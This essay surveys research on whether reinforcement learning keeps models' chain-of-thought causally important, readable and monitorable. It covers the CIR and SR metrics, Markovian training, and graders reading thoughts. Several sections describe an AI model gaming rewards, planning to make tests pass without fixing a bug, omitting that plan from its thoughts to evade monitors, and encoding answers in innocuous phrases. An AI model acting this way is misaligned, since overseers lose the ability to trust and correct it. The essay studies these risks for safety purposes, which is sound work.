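Developers already depend on this kind of oversight, which is easier when a model writes down its intention to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

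### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether the model's answer depends on its thought and whether somebody else could get from the thought to the answer.

Their measure for the first is Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. The program cuts the thought off after each token in turn and makes the model answer from what is left. If pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T its probability after all T tokens, then

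CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or any other. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed 0.69. A CIR near 0 means the model would have given the same answer after the first few words, so the rest of the thought made no difference.

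CIR and information gain can differ sharply. Each of the three hypothetical thoughts below is 100 tokens long and raises the probability of 408 from 0.10 to 0.95.

| Thought about 17 × 24 | Probability of 408 along the way | Gain | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first 5 tokens, then a justification | 0.10 for 5 tokens, then 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.02 |
| Derivation in steps | 0.10 for 40 tokens, 0.40 for 40, then 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
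| Filler, then the answer in the last 5 tokens | 0.10 for 95 tokens, then 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.41 |

CIR distinguishes the justification from the derivation, even though both earn the same gain. But it ranks the filler highest, because the answer stays undecided for longest there. CIR also doesn't use the reference answer, so a thought that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as well as one that leads it to the right answer.

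The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), would detect the filler. The program first deletes the model's answer from the thought wherever it appears word for word. A second model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, then tries to derive an answer from the thought, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

In the earlier example about packs of pencils, removing the 9 from the thought "27 × 2 is 54, and 54 ÷ 6 is 9" still leaves a division that the second model can do. If the thought is "It must be 9, which sounds right for a class", removing the 9 leaves nothing useful. GPT-4o-mini might work out the answer anyway if it sees the question, but without the question it has no useful information, so SR is 0.

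Peter Hase worked on both SR and LAS. LAS separates out explanations that give away the answer without the question, whereas SR counts this in a thought's favour once the literal answer is removed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues call SR permissive because a thought can skip steps and still pass. Deleting only exact matches of the answer would also leave "so nine packs" in place.

### What RLVR does to them

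ReasoningGym is a collection of more than 100 puzzles and reasoning tasks, each with a program that scores the answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues picked 40 tasks, favouring those where Qwen2.5-3B had some success but could still improve. They trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, limiting its thoughts to 1,024 tokens and rewarding only correct answers.

Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where the thoughts often shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the question. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B ended up writing "reasoning process here" as its thought, copying the placeholder from the prompt's formatting instructions.

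If such thoughts do nothing, a model that never writes them should learn the tasks equally well. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues checked this by repeating the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. Where either measure had ended high, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. This is the most convincing part of the study because it confirms by a separate test that the two measures identify thoughts the model doesn't need.

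Logging the average information gain would give the same warning, since it should be close to zero on those tasks.

The decline was not universal. CIR and SR rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That is not a general threshold, because both also rose on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11 to 56 percent. CIR rose there from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Whether the task requires written working may be a better predictor. Competition mathematics requires it, while a model can apparently learn to rotate a matrix without it. The rank correlation between a task's scores before and after training was 0.62 for SR and 0.40 for CIR, so training mostly built on the model's existing habits.

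Model size seems to help with SR. More tasks ended with a higher SR on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though CIR stayed near zero on some. At a much larger scale, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that, on average, reinforcement learning did not appear to make its models meaningfully harder to monitor. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their thoughts became shorter during training and monitoring became less reliable, which is a milder form of the same pattern.

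### Two remedies

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that RLVR failed on the worst tasks because the model almost never wrote useful reasoning that RLVR could reinforce. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write worked solutions. Before RLVR, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with SFT on the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answer. The results after RLVR are approximate.

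| Worked solutions used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without SFT and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. Surprisingly, even two to eight solutions changed SR so much. They can't have taught the model much about the tasks, but they may have shown it that a thought should contain intermediate results, which RLVR could then build on. The drawback is that this SFT relies on a stronger model's reasoning, which information-gain rewards are meant to avoid, though 64 examples is far fewer than the 152,000 in Tang, Fang and colleagues' mixed SFT.

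The other remedy needs no examples. The reward becomes

r = correctness + α × SR or r = correctness + β × CIR

To save time, the program computes CIR at ten points in the thought instead of at every token. Weights of 1.0 worked best. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy was about the same as with correctness alone. Three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 gave similar results, except that plain RLVR learned faster at the start. The researchers could not afford to repeat the SR runs, which call GPT-4o-mini for every thought.

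Unlike the no-thought baseline, CIR doesn't cancel within a group, because every thought has its own shortened versions.

A model could game either reward. It could raise SR by copying the question into its thought, so that the second model has the question in either case. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues ran a stricter test that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. A model could also raise CIR by writing filler and holding back the answer. They don't report a test for that, but SR rose when they rewarded CIR, and filler would have given GPT-4o-mini nothing to follow. A model judge also found concrete steps and calculations in more of the thoughts. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly ever solve, since the rewards carry no information about the right answer.

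### Taking the question away

CIR has to be rewarded because a model can always look back at the question and ignore its thought. Viteri and colleagues remove that option. Their model reads the question and writes a thought, and the program then deletes the question, so that the model has to predict the answer from the thought alone. They call this Markovian training, after processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. The reward is

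r(z) = log p(y | z) − log p₀(y | z₀)

The first term is the log-probability of the reference answer given the thought, without the question in the context. For the second term, the untrained model writes its own thought, z₀, and predicts the answer from it. The trained model's thought is therefore compared with an untrained model's thought, whereas information gain compares it with no thought. This difference does not affect the update, because all the thoughts in a group share one z₀, so the second term cancels, as RLP's baseline does.

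Training also includes the SFT term and a KL penalty. A strict limit of 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the dataset, keeps the thoughts short.

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model trained with the question visible. The first three numeric columns show percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Thought alone | Extra loss when the thought is damaged |
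|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with nearly all of the loss on MMLU and GSM8K. The MMLU score fell by 13 points, perhaps because 150 tokens are often too few to convey a long question with four options.

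The large gains over the untrained model are less impressive than they look. The untrained model scores below chance on MMLU. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues measured 76.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B before LaTRO training, when it could see the question and reason at normal length. Markovian training recovers only part of the accuracy lost to its own restrictions. The 100-token limit probably accounts for more of the shortfall than the missing question, since the model that could see the question reached only 63.3 percent.

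Before training, Llama's thoughts on the sums were either general advice about adding numbers in groups or a list of all the numbers followed by a wrong total. After training, Llama kept a running total, from 1 + 47 = 48 up to 683 + 78 = 761. The SFT term helped on the sums, where accuracy was only 81 percent without it, but on GSM8K the model did 5 points better without that term.

### Damaging the thoughts

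Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answers depended on the thoughts by corrupting between 20 and 100 percent of the thought in five ways: deleting random tokens, replacing random characters, changing digits, and cutting text from the beginning or the end. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy lost by the model that couldn't see the question, minus the average lost by the model that could.

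They ran the same test on Wikipedia, where the model reads 200 tokens, writes a 50-token thought and predicts the next 100 tokens. Damaging a fifth of the thought lowered the log-probability by 0.24 nats more for the model that relied on the thought alone. Damaging the whole thought increased this difference to 0.98 nats.

Much of this follows from the design, because a model with neither its thought nor the question can only guess, while the other model can still read the question. The test therefore confirms that the bottleneck works, but it is weaker evidence that the steps inside the thought matter. Changing digits is a better test of that, because it alters the reasoning and leaves the sentences intact. It hurt the model without the question less than the other model on GSM8K, by 1.3 points, and on the sums, by 4.3 points. SVAMP was the only dataset where it clearly hurt that model more,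 as expected, by 8.1 points. Both models still depended heavily on what they had written, since replacing a fifth of the characters on the sums ruined about half of their correct answers.

The bottleneck also doesn't stop a model from writing only "The answer is 408" as its thought. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model usually can't work out the answer while it reads the question, so it has to do the working in the thought. This is plausible for a sum of 15 numbers and less so for an easy multiple-choice question.

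On Wikipedia text, the bottleneck encouraged copying. For a sample passage about programmed cell death, the trained model's thought is mainly a shortened version of the passage, labeled "Compressed text". This summary helps prediction because the model can no longer see the passage, but it doesn't explain how the model reasoned about the passage.

Hiding the question would not expose the use of the postcode in the loan example either. The model can see the application while it writes the thought, so it could decide based on the postcode, write about credit history and then correctly predict "reject" from its own text. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that although the thought has to be sufficient for the answer, the model might have chosen the answer first and written the thought to fit. They do not claim full faithfulness.

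### Text that only the model can use

A model that both writes a thought and scores it could gradually develop a private code. Suppose the model favours option B on a multiple-choice question and happens to begin its thought with "Let us look at this carefully". The SFT term makes B slightly more likely after that opening, and the policy-gradient term then makes the opening more likely when the model favours B. After enough repetition, the phrase could stand for B, while a person reading the thought would see only a harmless remark.

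Hiding the question makes a code more useful, because information can then reach the answer only through the thought. Viteri and colleagues rely mainly on the KL penalty to prevent such codes, and they also expect gradient descent to find ordinary language more easily. The penalty strongly discourages gibberish but does little to discourage a code made of natural phrases. If a model picks one of four equally likely openings to signal one of four options, the divergence from its original writing is log 4, or 1.39 nats. With their penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.14. Raising the probability of the correct option from 0.25 to nearly 1 increases the reward by almost 1.39 nats, before the program rescales the rewards.

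However, stating the answer openly would earn the same gain. The model already knows plain language, and nothing in this reward favours a code over it. A code is worthwhile only if something penalises stating the answer plainly.

The experiments with other models support this. As Llama trained on GSM8K, Viteri and colleagues had Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 predict the answers from Llama's reasoning. The three models' predictions improved along with Llama's. GPT-2 is a much weaker model, so it is unlikely to have been able to use a sophisticated code that Llama had developed. Mistral's reasoning about Wikipedia text likewise became more useful for Llama's predictions.

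This is good evidence that the conclusions are in ordinary language, but weaker evidence that the steps are. In the GSM8K example from Viteri and colleagues, the written reasoning ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest, and any model can copy 108. Deleting the stated answer first, as SR does, would show whether GPT-2 could use the rest of the reasoning.

A different model could also compute the reward throughout training. A frozen scorer can't learn a new code, and a scorer from another family is unlikely to share the writer's quirks. But the writer can learn to exploit a fixed scorer's weaknesses. Intuitor's frozen copy gave high scores to responses with a second, already solved problem attached, and Gurung and Lapata's planner learned to copy passages that helped its frozen generator. A strong scorer can also fill in missing steps, so a weaker one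 may require more explicit reasoning.

A more basic limit is that a separate model's score measures whether the thought is useful to that model, and the model that wrote it might still ignore it. CIR has to use the writing model's own probabilities, while SR has to use another model's. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly identical SR scores, with a correlation of 0.97, but both models come from OpenAI, so the agreement is only modest evidence that the choice of scorer doesn't matter. For oversight, the reader that matters is a person. Viteri and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to inform a human reader in the same way, but leave studies with people to future work.

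### Should training reward the thought at all?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues argue for making the answer depend on the written reasoning. They found that rewarding only the answer left many thoughts vague or irrelevant, and that rewarding CIR or SR improved the thoughts without a lasting loss of accuracy. A thought that reads "reasoning process here" is useless to a monitor, even if training put little pressure on the reasoning.

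The argument against grading a model's thoughts is that the model may stop writing candid ones. For example, a coding model's thought might include a plan to make the tests pass without fixing the bug. If a grader reads the thought and lowers the reward, the model can restore the reward either by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the thought. Leaving it out is worse than no penalty, because the behaviour continues and the thought no longer warns the monitor. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of direct supervision. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that it can bring modest gains in performance but may also encourage undesirable hacking.

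Wang, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of checking a model's output while training models to make fewer factual errors. A language model either split the whole thought into separate claims and checked each one, checked only the final answer, or checked a summary that the trained model wrote after thinking. Checking the whole thought helped on questions about a supplied document but hurt on LongFact, a test of open-ended factual answers. The researchers suspect that the checker treated tentative or later corrected steps as false claims. They measured only accuracy, but the mechanism they propose would affect both accuracy and candour, because a model that loses reward for every false start learns to leave false starts out of its written reasoning.

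OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning runs on its most capable models. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had earlier discovered that graders had accidentally seen thoughts during some of the training of its recent models. It concluded that this had not damaged monitorability, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. So brief or incidental exposure may do little harm, but a reward designed around the content of thoughts is a different case.

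OpenAI seems to be giving monitoring more weight over time. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it has proposed shared industry safety standards. The criteria for passing the first capability limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI's stated reason is that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

### Where a likelihood reward falls

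At least the simplest reward based on p(y | x, z) is consistent with the purpose of OpenAI's guideline, although a literal reading would rule out all such rewards because the scoring model has the thought in its context. VeriFree showed that rewarding the probability of the reference answer gives the same update on average as checking a sampled answer for an exact match. That check doesn't use the thought, so the probability reward puts no more pressure on the thought than ordinary RLVR does. Taking the logarithm changes how much each thought counts, but the thought still affects the reward only through the probability of the answer. The coding model's plan to cheat would lower its reward only if the plan made the reference answer less likely.

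The same argument applies to Markovian training, which ties the answer to the thought by limiting the model's context, without judging the text. This makes it a more cautious remedy than an SR reward, in which GPT-4o-mini reads every thought. An SR reward is a grader in OpenAI's sense, even though it checks only whether the reasoning leads to an answer, not whether the reasoning is acceptable. CIR falls between the two because it uses only the model's own probabilities but rewards a property of the thought beyond its effect on the final answer.

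The equivalence with RLVR weakens as answers get longer, because an exact match becomes practically impossible and no answer-checking program would give a comparable signal. The likelihood of a long answer also depends heavily on tone and phrasing. For example, the reference might be a polite reply to a customer whose complaint is justified. A thought that reads "we are clearly at fault here, but the policy is to admit nothing" may make the courteous wording less likely than a bland thought would, and training would then suppress the franker thought. A monitor would see less candid reasoning as a result, even though the reward was not designed to penalise candour. Using a separate scoring model adds to the risk, since the reward then depends on how the thought changes the likelihood that model assigns to the answer.

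Likelihood rewards can also make a model harder to monitor without making its thoughts less honest, because the chain of thought can collapse on long answers and leave a monitor almost nothing to read. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

None of these experiments measured candour directly. CIR and the damage tests measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, while SR and the tests with other models measure whether a reader can follow it. To test candour directly, researchers could plant a hint in some of the prompts, as in the work on biased answers, train the model with a likelihood reward, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint before and after training.
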